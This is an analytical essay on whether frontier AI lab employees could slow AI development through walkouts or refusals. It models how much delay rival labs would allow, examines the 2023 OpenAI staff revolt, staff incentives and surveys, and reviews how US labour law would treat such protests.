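### The case for acting soon

Some supporters of staff action want it to happen quickly, because AI may soon do enough of the research for the labs to manage without most researchers. The May proposal's author, replying to a comment on *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, wrote that most people think the labs still need their researchers and that a walkout would slow them. The reply agreed, however, that the opportunity may be closing.

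Junior staff do seem replaceable. Noam Brown, a senior researcher at OpenAI, said he would choose the company's GPT-5.6 model over a human research intern for most tasks, according to The Information's *Nvidia's New Hedge Against Chip Competitors?*. One OpenAI team stopped holding sessions to help researchers fix broken experiments because so few people still came. The team's members have therefore lost some of their power to disrupt research. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

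The people who still make the decisions may gain leverage for a while. As agents take over the easier work, OpenAI expects the tasks hardest to automate to become the main bottleneck. If one researcher directs ten agents, her absence could stop much more work than it would have in 2024. Leverage may therefore concentrate in a smaller group before it disappears. That would make a mass movement of ordinary staff more urgent, but an agreement among a few research leads might be about as powerful in a year as it is now.

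Self-sustaining acceleration wouldn't necessarily let labs do without staff either. Cunningham and colleagues define it as AI being able to speed up its own progress without any growth in human labour or computing. Their definition assumes that researchers stay, so it doesn't show what would happen if they left. Cunningham and colleagues roughly calculate that such acceleration would require each one-point rise on Epoch AI's index of model capabilities to make AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimate that the gain per point has been about 9% since coding agents appeared, though it has been rising.

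Acting early has drawbacks too. A small walkout that failed would show management how little it had lost, and would give it a reason to automate the strikers' jobs first. Staff may also find it easier to recruit colleagues after another serious accident. Shrinking leverage is a good reason to start organising now, because organising takes months, but it doesn't show that now is the best time to strike.

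### How far other labs limit the delay

Suppose the participating labs are about to reach a new level of capability when they stop completely for *K* months, and the best non-participating lab is *L* months behind them. The participating labs then reach that level *K* months late. The non-participating lab, if it continues at its usual pace, reaches it *L* months after the stop begins. The stop therefore delays the frontier by at most the smaller of *K* and *L*.

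If the participating labs stop for six months and the best non-participating lab is four months behind, the delay is four months. When the strikers return, that lab is two months ahead of them.

Few refusals would stop a lab completely. In the earlier example, a six-month walkout by 20% of researchers is equivalent to stopping the whole lab for about 19 days. If the lab's nearest rival is two months behind, the lab keeps its lead and the rival does not shorten the delay. A small walkout would barely slow AI with or without China, so the objection that China will carry on anyway matters mainly for large, long refusals that could delay the frontier by several months.

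Each stoppage also uses up some of the labs' lead. If labs that are five months ahead stop for three months, their lead shrinks to two. A second three-month stoppage could then delay the frontier by only two months, unless the labs had extended their lead in the meantime.

The closest competitors outside a refusal may well be American. In May a commenter on the conditional pledge proposal compared scores on Epoch AI's index. OpenAI's best model had 160 points, Meta's 155 and xAI's 154. Anthropic's leading models were improving by the equivalent of 13.6 points a year, and at that rate five or six points is a lag of four to five months. Meta's model had been out for a month and xAI's for three, so both companies had probably made progress since. The commenter put their lag at 2 to 5 months and concluded that a year-long pause would need people at xAI to take part. This estimate is one forum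 user's arithmetic, and it predates Astra.

The Arena leaderboard, which rates models by having people vote between them, shows an even smaller gap for xAI. In March 2026, Anthropic's best model scored 1,503 and xAI's scored 1,495, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Under the Elo formula used in chess, that gap means people would prefer Anthropic's model only about 51% of the time. But chat preferences are a poor guide to which lab could build the next dangerous system.

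The best Chinese models were further behind, with Alibaba at 1,449 and DeepSeek at 1,424. People would prefer Anthropic's model to Alibaba's about 58% of the time. In March, by Stanford HAI's figures, the best closed model led the best open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run) by 3.3%, up from 0.5% in August 2024. Neither set of figures converts directly into a lead in months. By the summer, Axios described Chinese open-weight models as closing the gap. Stanford HAI and Axios may simply be describing different months, but whether the gap is growing or shrinking, a refusal at American labs could not recall a model that people had already downloaded.

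The next table applies the formula to stoppages of two lengths. The lag for Chinese labs is an assumption, because their scores don't give one in months.

| Best lab still working | Its lag | Maximum delay from a 3-month stop | From a 12-month stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI or Meta, low estimate | 2 months | 2 months | 2 months |
| xAI or Meta, high estimate | 5 months | 3 months | 5 months |
| A Chinese lab, if xAI and Meta stop too | 8 months (assumed) | 3 months | 8 months |

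Getting staff at xAI and Meta to join would add little to a three-month stoppage, but it could make a year-long one much more effective. A short stoppage is also much easier to organise, so organisers without support at xAI have little reason to aim for a year.

### Followers who copy, and staff who change sides

The formula assumes that the non-participating lab works at its usual pace, but followers partly depend on leaders. They read the leaders' papers, hire their staff, train on their models' answers and learn from each release what is possible. If the leaders stop, the follower can still catch up with what they have already done, but it has to work out any further advances itself.

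Suppose the outsider is three months behind, the leaders stop for a year, and the outsider makes new discoveries at half the leaders' usual speed. A capability that the leaders would have reached in six months without the pause would take the outsider fifteen months, with three to catch up and twelve to develop it. The leaders would reach it after eighteen months, including the year they stopped. The capability therefore arrives nine months late, three times the delay in the simple calculation.

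The outsider could also speed up, because customers might switch to it, investors might give it more money, and researchers might join it. If it moved at one and a half times the leaders' usual pace once it had caught up, it would reach the same capability after seven months, a delay of only one month. It would reach a capability that had been a year away after eleven months, a month sooner than if there had been no stoppage.

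AI researchers readily move between rival labs. Verdict reports that two founders of Thinking Machines left for OpenAI in January 2026, and that Daniel Gross left Safe Superintelligence, a start-up that emphasises safety, for Meta. These people weren't protesting about danger, and someone who strikes because she fears AI is unlikely to take a job at a lab she considers more reckless. Her colleagues who didn't want to strike are probably more likely to join a rival. A capabilities researcher who can't run experiments for months because of a strike would be easy to poach. A short stoppage with a fixed end date would give people less reason to leave.

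Anthropic argues that one lab pausing alone "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the wider deliberation that is missing. It also warns that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if the least cautious developers caught up. Anthropic has an obvious interest in this argument, since it gives the company a reason to continue its work. But the argument is hard to dismiss for any stoppage that lasts longer than the participating labs' lead over their competitors. After a shorter stoppage, those labs would still be ahead, and safety researchers would have had some extra time.

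### What would worry an executive

An executive facing a strike threat would compare the cost of giving in with the likely loss from refusing. If, for example, she thinks there is a 30% chance that staff will stop work, and that a stoppage would cost the company $1 billion, she should be willing to pay up to $300 million to avoid it. Staff therefore need both a believable threat and a demand that would cost the company less than the expected loss. Giving independent evaluators access to unreleased models might cost well under $300 million, but ending capabilities work almost certainly wouldn't.

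If a strike can end only when AI is safe, the company has nothing to negotiate, because no executive can deliver that in a few weeks. Staff who name a specific change and promise to return when it happens give executives a way to end the strike. They also need to name enough participants, or prove their number through a third party, for executives to see which work would stop. The threat would be strongest shortly before a large training run, when a strike would leave chips that are very expensive to operate sitting idle.

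Close competition makes the threat stronger. If the nearest rival is a year behind, an executive can tolerate losing 19 days. If it is two weeks behind, the same delay loses her the lead, and perhaps some important customers and researchers. But the stoppage then sets the frontier back by at most two weeks. Staff therefore have the most power over their employer when a stoppage would do the least to slow AI directly. This is a reason to use the threat to win lasting changes inside the lab, or commitments from several labs, rather than to use the stoppage itself to delay development.

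Supporters reasonably reply that delay may not be the main benefit of a walkout. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* suggests that the public probably takes researchers' willingness to keep building AI as a sign that the dangers can't be very serious. A walkout would challenge that impression more forcefully than another petition. The paper expresses hope that a stoppage would draw governments' attention as well as buy them a little time.

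If a walkout raised the chance of a verified, government-backed slowdown of twelve months by five percentage points, it would add 18 days of delay on average. That is almost as much as the direct effect of a fifth of one lab's researchers stopping work for six months. A one-week walkout might send much the same message with a small fraction of the sacrifice.

The five points are a guess, and the effect could be negative. Officials who worry mainly about China might respond by making strikes at AI labs harder or by helping the companies replace the strikers. They could more easily dismiss the walkout if few strikers worked on capabilities, or if the strikers had also asked for guaranteed pay, because it would then look like an ordinary labour dispute.

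## Whether organised staff would push for caution or for speed

In November 2023 nearly all of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the board that had dismissed Sam Altman resigned, and within days Altman was chief executive again. This was the strongest show of staff power at a frontier lab so far, and the employees were not trying to slow AI development. Advocates of organising lab employees for a slowdown should consider whether most of them would use their power that way.

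### The revolt at OpenAI

At the time, a non-profit board controlled OpenAI, and its duty was to the mission of benefiting humanity rather than to investors. The board dismissed Altman on Friday 17 November. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and a board member, had written the board a memo accusing Altman of setting executives against one another and of a "consistent pattern of lying". He confirmed this in court in May 2026, according to Fortune (2026).

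About 500 OpenAI employees had signed a letter to the board by Monday morning, and more than 700 had signed by the afternoon, according to Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns*. By the end of the day, 747 of 770 employees (97%) had signed, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). The signers complained that the board had given no specific examples of what Altman had done wrong. Sutskever, who had changed sides, also signed.

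Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, guaranteed a job to anyone who wanted to leave OpenAI, and the head of Salesforce offered to match their pay. Fortune (2023) credits the threat of a mass departure with ending the dispute, because losing so many people would have badly damaged OpenAI.

Microsoft's guarantee meant that signers didn't have to fear unemployment. Most senior managers sided with the signers, and an employee who didn't sign risked becoming one of a few dozen people known not to want the boss back. Employees who stopped work to slow AI would have none of these advantages. No rival would hire them all to do less research, and their managers would probably oppose them. So the revolt is good evidence that a lab can't survive losing nearly everyone, but it doesn't show that staff could organise as quickly against their executives.

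### Money, colleagues or speed

Many employees had a lot of money at stake. Investors led by Thrive Capital had offered to buy staff shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. Fortune (2023) reported that the sale was due to close at the start of December and that the money had not yet arrived. Its reporter also understood that a venture capital firm had helped draft the letter.

Staff later told Business Insider that they had not wanted to work at Microsoft. They thought it was bureaucratic and expected to lose money there. DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip* (2023) summarises these interviews. In Wccftech's summary, a former employee calls the threat to move to Microsoft a bluff, and others describe feeling pressure to sign the letter. If most signers were bluffing, they wanted to keep OpenAI intact, along with their jobs and shares in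 it.

Loyalty to colleagues mattered as well. Several staff members posted that OpenAI was nothing without its people, and Fortune (2023) quoted one researcher who wrote "This is not a civil war". Sutskever testified that he signed the letter to try to keep the company from being destroyed. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher who didn't sign, agreed that the board should resign but objected that the letter did not ask for an independent replacement. He too noticed pressure to sign.

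OpenAI's board had not presented its dismissal of Sam Altman as a decision about safety or pace, so an employee could support the company's mission and still think the board had handled the matter badly. That is roughly what the employees who signed the letter wrote. Some critics nonetheless concluded that nearly all of OpenAI's employees must have opposed its founding principles, since the board existed to stop commercial interests from overriding the mission.

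Staff therefore did not revolt to speed up research, but the revolt probably made a future slowdown harder. It showed directors that they could lose the whole company by overruling a popular chief executive. Like the dismissal, a sudden pause would threaten employees' jobs, their teams and the value of their shares. Today's staff might respond differently, because at least four in five of OpenAI's employees in March 2026 had joined since the revolt.

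### Reasons to expect a majority for speed

An employee who owns shares loses money if a pause makes the company less valuable. The researcher from the earlier example, who has $4 million of unvested equity, would lose $1.2 million if a year-long pause cut the share price by 30%. If the pause reduced her risk of dying because of AI by one percentage point, and she cared only about herself, she should accept that loss only if she valued her survival at more than $120 million. Once she counts everyone else who might die, the loss looks small compared with the benefit. These numbers are invented, but they show how somebody could sincerely fear AI and still have a strong financial reason to oppose a pause.

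Selling shares weakens this motive. An employee who has sold most of her vested shares has less to lose if the price falls, so staff may become somewhat more willing to accept a pause after a stock market listing than just before one.

People also choose where to work, and some researchers are said to have left Google for OpenAI and similar companies because they found Google too slow and cautious. Participants in an interview study, *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026), said that others move from universities to the labs because they are "deep believers" in what AI will become. Someone who has spent years making models more capable, and is proud of the results, will probably find it hard to accept that the work should stop.

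Believing that AI will soon be extremely powerful can make people want caution as well as speed, because it makes disaster seem more plausible and the work more exciting. One lab researcher told Field and colleagues that company leaders themselves raised worries about self-improving AI and encouraged staff to think about them, whereas some academics said that raising such ideas at a university could damage a person's reputation. The labs may therefore attract people who are unusually enthusiastic, unusually worried, or both.

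Brookings published the opposite view, that employees may care more about AI's risks than executives do. Its author argues that staff hear more criticism, have less pride invested in past decisions, come from a wider range of backgrounds and have less reason to maximise the share price above all else. The last point looks weaker than it did in early 2025, because many employees now own so much equity. The other points are plausible, but the author also mentions an urge at some labs to hire only "true believers", which would make staff less critical over time.

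Resignations could also leave the remaining staff a little more comfortable, on average, with the current pace, unless the labs replace those who leave with people who are equally worried. Bloomberg reported that several people who worked on safety had left the major labs in the months before September 2026.

### What a pause would do to capabilities staff

*Employee Incentives Make AGI Lab Pauses More Costly*, a forum post prompted partly by the 2023 staff revolt at OpenAI, considers a company that has promised to pause if its models become too dangerous. If it paused overnight, the people training its most advanced models would have little to do, and some might lose their jobs. The author wouldn't be surprised by a backlash as large as the one at OpenAI.

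Capabilities researchers would be well placed to lead staff opposition to a pause. They often have high status and have been at the company longer than most product staff, so colleagues may follow them. They could also take their knowledge to a lab that had not paused. The lab that paused would then fall behind, and the other lab would reach dangerous capabilities sooner. An executive who expects this has a reason never to pause, even if she thinks a pause is justified.

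The post suggests several remedies:

- Employees could get early warning, perhaps through an internal prediction market on whether the company will pause within the next year.
- The company could keep an up-to-date plan for moving people to other work.
- Unhappy staff could take paid leave, for several years if necessary.
- Managers could build a culture in which people expect to make small personal sacrifices for safety.
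- Companies could promise one another to pause together, so that a researcher who wanted to continue would have fewer places to go.

A commenter added that labs should pay staff mainly in cash, because shares in future profits would lose much of their value in a pause. Another suggested that labs buy back the shares they had given out. This would now be extremely expensive, and a company whose staff hold as much equity as Anthropic's could probably afford to buy back shares from only a small group.

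Other commenters thought the problem was more manageable. Software companies often move whole teams to new projects. The people who keep servers running mostly don't mind what the servers are used for, and good researchers probably already have ideas for safety projects. One person suggested giving every employee a "pause role", a project to join if capabilities work stopped. A more pessimistic commenter pointed out that a lab paying researchers not to work would spend money while losing its lead, and that tens of thousands of newcomers could eventually learn the same skills elsewhere.

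Preparing these roles seems worthwhile, since it costs little compared with losing a research team. But a role in safety research would not satisfy somebody who joined a lab to build the world's most capable model. Such a person might prefer a job at a competitor to three years of paid leave.

OpenAI's partial pause in the summer of 2026 did not set off a public revolt like the one in 2023. That is mildly reassuring, but the company halted only some of its work and moved much of the computing power to other models. Staff could also expect the restrictions to end soon. A pause of a year or more would be a much harder test of whether staff would accept one.

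### What staff thought in 2026

By September some OpenAI researchers were publicly questioning the pace of AI development. Aidan Clark wrote that he was wondering for the first time whether things were moving too fast, and Boaz Barak warned that things could go very badly in many ways. Reporter.gr's *Η AI καλπάζει τρομακτικά γρήγορα*, a Greek article that draws on Reuters, reports that some employees at OpenAI and Anthropic wanted their leaders to agree on when and how to slow down. The Irish Times quoted the investor Roy Bahat as saying that even-handed researchers inside the labs were "now sounding terrified".

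These statements make it hard to argue that only a few safety specialists are worried. But they don't show what most employees think, because journalists look for people with something striking to say, and employees who are content with their jobs have little reason to contact a reporter.

Many more people signed the July petition, Pacing the Frontier, but they were still only about 4 to 10% of frontier lab staff. If 8% signed, the share of staff who agreed with the text could have been 16%, with half of them signing, or about half, with only one in six signing. Mowshowitz thought the organisers had concentrated on senior people, so many junior employees may never have been asked to sign. The signers also wanted the means to slow down later, so even if most staff agreed with the petition, that would not mean most wanted to slow down now.

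Surveys offer only limited evidence of what lab staff would push for. In a 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts, cited by Fortune, the typical machine learning researcher put the chance of AI causing human extinction or something similarly severe at 5%. The figure rose to 10% when the question specifically mentioned losing control of advanced AI. But the survey covered the whole field, so its results may not match opinion at the labs.

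GovAI's *New Survey* pooled responses from people at the labs with those from academics and members of civil society groups. Of 92 experts invited, 51 replied. They rated how strongly they agreed or disagreed with 50 statements about what labs should do, and broadly supported many safety practices. But the statements didn't mention what respondents would have to give up for these precautions, which made them easy to agree with.

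The interview study by Field and colleagues is more directly relevant. They invited 182 researchers and interviewed 25 in August and September 2025, including seven who worked at frontier labs and four who used to. Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. Almost all favoured more transparency, but they were divided over red lines, which the interviewers defined as limits that should trigger a big response from developers or governments.

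One current lab researcher thought AI might reach a threshold set today and turn out to be "not that big of a deal", in which case a ban would have held back useful progress. Another expected checking compliance to be "a nightmare". Some of these people may have become more cautious after AI agents hacked Hugging Face the following July. The sample is also small and far from random. Even so, the answers are a warning to organisers that people can be frightened of automated research and still oppose a fixed rule for stopping it.

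Nobody appears to have published a representative survey asking lab staff whether they would accept a slowdown. A forum commenter suggested a good question for Anthropic's engineers and researchers, which is how likely they would be, on a scale from 1 to 10, to agree to stop work for two years on full salary if Amodei asked them to and would otherwise dismiss them. They would then answer again assuming that Anthropic and OpenAI were both one to three years from building AGI, meaning AI with roughly human-level general ability.

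This would test whether staff would accept a pause ordered by management, and whether they became more willing as the danger approached, but not whether they would defy management to get one. The survey in *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* would test that by asking about a pledge. A better survey would also ask about equity, since a promise of full salary does not protect the value of a person's shares.

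### When a minority can act without a majority

In a hypothetical lab of 1,000 researchers, 100 want a twelve-month pause, 250 want three months, and 650 want none. The average preference is about two months, but any proposal to pause would lose a vote by 650 to 350. Under majority rule, the median employee's preference decides the outcome, and here that preference is for no pause.

A hundred employees who want a pause can stop working without winning a vote, and they could disrupt the lab if they include most of the people who run large training jobs. But a hundred capabilities researchers who threatened to leave if the lab paused would have much the same power.

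Executives would then have to judge which group cared more. Most people who prefer speed probably wouldn't resign over an outside audit or a month's delay to one model, so a determined minority could win demands like these. The other researchers would lose much more from a year-long pause. They might do the strikers' work, write their own letter or take jobs at a rival lab.

Staff have since pressured a senior OpenAI executive into backing down on a smaller matter. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) uses Slack messages to describe the internal politics. The dispute seems to have been about the company's views on AI policy and politics, which most employees could argue about without putting their shares at risk.

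A minority of staff who favour caution would need wider support to win a ballot, such as one on official union recognition. Losing could be worse than not holding a vote, because executives could tell lawmakers that their own researchers had rejected a slowdown. Winning would make it harder to dismiss the supporters as a few alarmists. The result might also depend on who could vote. Sales and product staff may be less attached to the research than researchers are, but many of them also own shares and so may have a financial reason to favour speed.

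People discussing an AI workers' union online disagreed about whether it would push for caution. One sceptic doubted that staff were more cautious than shareholders and managers, and added that a union less cautious than policymakers could do harm by lobbying them. A supporter replied that the right comparison was between a company that had to bargain with a union and one that didn't. The supporter knew of no union that had ever made going faster its priority.

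Bargaining tends to slow a company down when managers want to change something. But at an AI lab, where rapid research is normal, a pause would itself be a change. If managers needed the union's consent to reorganise teams or suspend projects, a workforce that preferred speed could delay a pause. The supporter's argument is therefore strongest for risky practices that are new, such as handing more of the research to AI, because staff could refuse them before they became routine.

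### Fear of being automated

Researchers' comments give some support to Alexander's hope that recursive self-improvement could unite staff. In six of the 25 interviews by Field and colleagues, people worried that self-improving AI would leave humans without work or relevance. The Executive Brief's *Anthropic employee's quote shows AI work has turned into a blur* reports that an employee quoted in a company blog post felt, on good days, that nothing they did mattered because everything was automated.

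But a slowdown could threaten jobs as well. A researcher who thinks AI is safe may see both a pause and automation as threats to her job. If she owns $4 million of equity and automating the research would raise its value by half, she would gain $2 million, which might make up for several years of lost salary.

Whether the two groups could work together depends on what they asked for.

| Demand | People afraid for their jobs | People afraid of losing control of AI |
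|---|---|---|
| Regular figures on how much research AI does | Useful as a warning | Useful as a warning |
| A researcher must approve each important automated experiment | Keeps people in work | Keeps people in control, if they have time to check properly |
| A limit on how much research AI may do alone | Protects jobs directly | Slows the most worrying kind of progress |
| Guaranteed pay and vesting after redundancy | Solves most of the problem | Doesn't reduce the danger |
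| A pause on training larger models | May put jobs at risk | Slows progress directly |

The two groups could agree on the first three demands. An offer of guaranteed pay could split the groups, so organisers could ask for the approval rule and the limit first, while the groups still needed each other.

Even a shared demand could end up protecting only jobs. Suppose the company agreed that a person must approve every important experiment, then gave each researcher 200 to approve a day. In an eight-hour day, that leaves less than two and a half minutes for each experiment. The researchers would keep their jobs but couldn't examine the work properly. People who wanted the rule for safety would have to negotiate how much time reviewers get and whether they can stop an experiment. They would also need their colleagues to support terms that slowed everyone down.

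## What labour law protects

The way staff word a demand also affects whether a company may dismiss them for making it. Most US employees work at will, so an employer can dismiss them for any reason that no law forbids. The most important law for joint action is the *National Labor Relations Act* of 1935. Section 7 gives employees the right to engage in "concerted activities" for "mutual aid or protection", and section 8 forbids employers to interfere with that right. Lawyers call joint action that meets this test "protected concerted activity". The National Labor Relations Board, a federal agency, decides most disputes about it, and the federal courts review the Board's decisions.

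No published decision seems to concern AI researchers who withheld work to slow AI development, so the table's entries are predictions based on cases about other workers.

| What staff do | How US law would probably treat it | What could change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Send management a joint letter | Protects it if it concerns working conditions | Whether a danger to the public counts |
| Walk out over safety | Protects it on the same condition, but the company may hire permanent replacements | Whether the company broke labour law first |
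| Stay at work but refuse capabilities tasks | Doesn't protect it | Whether the task was optional or illegal |
| Strike to change a rival lab's conduct | Probably doesn't protect it, and may forbid it | Whether staff also have a dispute with their own employer |

### Which staff the Act covers

Researchers don't lose protection by being highly educated or well paid. Congress expressly included professional employees, whose work is mainly intellectual and requires consistent judgment. It excluded supervisors, who include people with authority to hire, discipline, direct, assign or reward other employees, and people whose recommendations on such matters carry weight. Having one of these powers is enough if using it takes independent judgment. A team lead whose reviews largely determine her colleagues' bonuses is probably a supervisor, but one who only keeps a project on schedule probably isn't.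 Directing AI agents doesn't make someone a supervisor, because the definition concerns authority over other employees.

The courts also exclude managerial employees, who make company policy or carry it out with real discretion. In the *Yeshiva University* case (1980), the Supreme Court put the university's professors in this group because they effectively ran its academic affairs. But it added that professionals don't become managers just by using their judgment on projects assigned to them. On that reasoning, the Act covers a researcher who designs experiments, but probably not a research director who decides which models the company will train. OnLabor, a labour law blog, reported in December 2025 that a federal appeals court had rejected a broad reading of this exclusion. That decision could help senior technical staff, although it came from the Fourth Circuit, which doesn't cover California.

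These exclusions matter a great deal for a strike by a dozen senior people. The researchers whose absence would hurt a lab most are also the most likely to be supervisors or managers, whom a company can generally dismiss for joining a protest.

### A joint letter to management

Advocates of staff organisations are right that two people are enough for concerted activity. The NLRB's *Employee Rights* page defines it as action by two or more employees over their terms and conditions of employment, whether or not they have a union. One employee can sometimes qualify, for example by raising a complaint on behalf of a group. In 2023 the board broadened what it counts as concerted, according to OnLabor's *September 1, 2023* (2023).

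However many people sign, they must also be seeking mutual aid or protection as employees. The leading case on this requirement is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Eastex, Inc. v. National Labor Relations Board* (1978). A Texas paper company had stopped its employees from handing out a union newsletter. One part of the newsletter opposed adding the state's ban on compulsory union membership to the state constitution, and another criticised the president for vetoing a minimum wage increase. The company argued that the Act protected only disputes over matters the employer could control.

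The court rejected this argument by seven votes to two. It held that employees keep their protection when they try to "improve their lot as employees" by other routes, such as appealing to legislators, and when they support the staff of other employers. The paper workers already earned more than the minimum wage, but the court accepted the board's view that a higher minimum tends to raise other wages. The link to working conditions can therefore be fairly indirect, but the court warned that at some point the link becomes "so attenuated" that the Act no longer applies. It left the board to find that point case by case.

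The Act would very probably protect a letter in which a group of lab employees asks managers for more staff on an overworked testing team, protection for people who report problems, and notice before AI takes over parts of their jobs. A request to delay a model because it might kill people has a much weaker connection with anyone's working conditions. The claim that many safety demands are also workplace demands is therefore true of the letter, but not necessarily of the request for a delay.

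Gaskins (2026) argues in *Sustainability Meets Solidarity* that the Act can also protect employees who campaign on climate change if they present it as a workplace issue. Lab staff could similarly present an AI catastrophe as a threat to their own safety at work. But Gaskins's reading of the law is a proposal, not a settled rule. The comparison is also imperfect, because hotter summers are especially hard on people who work outdoors, whereas an AI catastrophe would presumably harm lab researchers no more than their neighbours.

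The board read the Act narrowly in a case that seems closer to the second letter. In *Waters of Orchard Park* (2004), two nursing home employees phoned a state hotline to report excessive heat in the building. The board held that the Act didn't protect them, because they had acted out of concern for the patients rather than about their own working conditions. A lab could argue that researchers who fear for the public are in the same position. The researchers might reply that their work creates the danger, and that being made to do it is a condition of their employment. Neither the board nor a court appears to have ruled on these arguments for AI.

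Adding a paragraph about staffing to a letter about extinction might not protect the whole letter. In the *Eastex* case, the appeals court thought that including some protected material couldn't protect material that was clearly unprotected, and the U.S. Supreme Court declined to decide whether that was right. A demand that concerns the employees' work would be safer, such as a limit on how many automated experiments one person must approve in a day.

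Publishing the letter adds another risk. In *Jefferson Standard* (1953), the Supreme Court upheld the dismissal of television technicians for disloyalty. They had handed out leaflets attacking the quality of their station's programmes without mentioning their labour dispute. Lab staff who publicly call their company's product dangerous should therefore explain how the criticism relates to a dispute about their work. California's separate ban on punishing employees for political activity may also help staff who petition the government.

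### A walkout over safety

On 5 January 1959, seven machinists in Baltimore left work together because their shop was too cold. The furnace had broken down overnight, and the temperature outside had fallen to 11°F (about −12°C). They had no union and made no formal demand. The company fired them for leaving without permission, but the U.S. Supreme Court ruled in their favour in *National Labor Relations Board v. Washington Aluminum Co* (1962).

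Under this ruling, researchers wouldn't need a union to be protected, and a lab couldn't justify dismissing them by citing a rule against leaving work. It also couldn't win by proving that the walkout was unwise, because the court held that it didn't matter whether the workers' decision to stop work was reasonable. The machinists were protected even though their company was already trying to repair the furnace when they left. A lab therefore couldn't defend a dismissal just by arguing that its staff had exaggerated the danger of AI.

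But the researchers would still have to connect their walkout with their working conditions. They could probably do that if they stopped work over excessive hours in the testing team or plans to automate their jobs. A walkout over the speed of AI development would be far less certain to be protected. The court also listed kinds of joint action that the Act doesn't protect, including action that is violent, unlawful or in breach of contract. A researcher who has agreed not to strike could breach their contract by walking out.

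Union recognition wouldn't give staff control over the company's research plans. A company must bargain with a recognised union over pay, hours and other working conditions, but not over every business decision that affects jobs. In *First National Maintenance Corp. v. NLRB*, a cleaning company had ended its contract with a nursing home. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the company had to bargain over the effects on its workers, but not over the decision itself. By analogy, a lab would probably have to bargain over severance pay if it closed a team, but not over whether to train a larger model.

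Automated research falls somewhere between these examples. A company usually has to bargain if it brings in AI mainly to save on labour, but usually doesn't if it is changing the direction of its business. A lab would surely claim that it was automating research to go faster, not to save on salaries. Rutgers' *How Labor Movements May Help Rebalance Power in the Technology Sector* describes work by two scholars, May and Paris, who conclude that AI's "ambiguous status as a subject of bargaining" holds back organising around it.

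Section 7 covers more than bargaining, so the limits on bargaining don't fully determine what staff may protest about. An informal group has more freedom than a recognised union in one respect, because a recognised union breaks the law if it refuses to sign a contract until the company gives way on a subject outside working conditions.

### Replacements, human or otherwise

An employer can't dismiss people for joining a strike that the Act protects, but the strikers may not get their jobs back straight away. In *Mackay Radio* (1938), the Supreme Court allowed employers to keep the replacements they had hired during a strike over pay or conditions, so strikers may have to wait for a suitable vacancy. This rule would probably worry sales staff more than the engineers who know how to run the largest training jobs.

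Strikers are better protected when they protest against an employer's breach of labour law. If a lab unlawfully dismissed two organisers and their colleagues walked out in response, it couldn't permanently replace the strikers. OnLabor's *Automation as Retaliation* points out that this rule covers replacement by technology as well as by people.

It is less clear whether a lab could permanently replace ordinary strikers with AI. The article argues that courts should sometimes treat automation during a strike as unlawful retaliation. A lab could fairly easily offer another explanation, since it was already automating research before the strike. The strikers' case would be much stronger if managers had automated only the strikers' jobs.

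### When work is abnormally dangerous

Some workers have additional protection if they stop work because of danger. Under section 502 of a 1947 US labour law (United States Code, *Saving provisions*, 2022), people who stop work in good faith because of "abnormally dangerous conditions" at their workplace aren't legally on strike. This can protect them even if their contract forbids striking. In the *Knight Morley* case in the 1950s, workers who buffed metal walked out when a blower stopped clearing dust from their room, and the National Labor Relations Board upheld their right to do so despite a no-strike agreement.

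The Supreme Court held in *Gateway Coal* (1974) that sincere fear must be backed by objective evidence of an abnormal danger. In *TNS, Inc. v. NLRB* (2002), a U.S. Court of Appeals accepted the board's findings that employees had honestly believed their conditions were abnormally dangerous and that this belief had contributed to the stoppage.

A researcher who expects AI to cause a catastrophe might meet the good-faith requirement and still fail, because the section covers danger "at the place of employment" and is hard to apply to a danger that threatens everyone on Earth equally. A leak of a dangerous substance in a company's biology laboratory would fit the section much better.

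### Staying at work but refusing tasks

An employee who refuses only capabilities work has less legal protection than one who strikes, though she may think her refusal is milder. Lawyers call refusing some tasks while continuing to do others a partial strike. In *Montgomery Ward* (1946), office staff kept working but refused to process orders from another of the company's sites, where workers were on strike. The court held that employees couldn't stay at work, accept their wages and choose which of their assigned tasks to do.

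The same reasoning would probably apply to a researcher who came to the office and did only safety work. Her employer could dismiss her for refusing assigned tasks even if the safety work was valuable and her colleagues had made the same choice. This affects the May 2026 pledge, which would let signers keep coming to work while refusing capabilities tasks. They would have better protection if they stopped all work and gave up their pay.

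Repeated one-day walkouts carry a similar risk. Staff might prefer them because they cost less than a long strike and can be timed to disrupt a training run. A single short walkout can qualify for protection, but the board has treated planned series of brief strikes as unprotected, and there is no exact number at which protection ends.

Employees can safely turn down work that is optional. Some researchers can choose between projects, and a group that chooses not to join one isn't refusing an assignment. But the group's members might lose their protection if a manager made the project mandatory and they still refused.

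California also protects employees who refuse to take part in breaking the law. This could matter because the state's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. Employees who refused a manager's instruction to skip a test that the framework required could argue that the instruction was illegal. The argument appears to be untested, and it wouldn't cover a refusal to train a model that complied with the framework.

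### A strike over what another lab does

In the looped transformer example, each staff group threatens to strike if its own company builds the less readable model. Anthropic's staff would be pressuring their own employer over its own conduct, even if they had promised OpenAI's staff that they would strike. Their protection would depend mainly on whether the choice of model affected their working conditions. A reviewer might argue that she couldn't do her job properly if she had to approve the work of a model whose reasoning she couldn't read. An agreement between the groups would also raise antitrust questions.

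OpenAI's staff would have a weaker claim to legal protection if they struck until Anthropic abandoned its model, because OpenAI couldn't meet that demand. In *Eastex*, the U.S. Supreme Court rejected the idea that employees may speak only about matters their employer controls, but in a footnote it quoted a scholar who thought the argument for leaving economic pressure unprotected in such cases was more convincing. The court didn't adopt this view as a rule, but the footnote suggests that a joint statement criticising Anthropic would have a better chance of protection than a strike against OpenAI over Anthropic's conduct.

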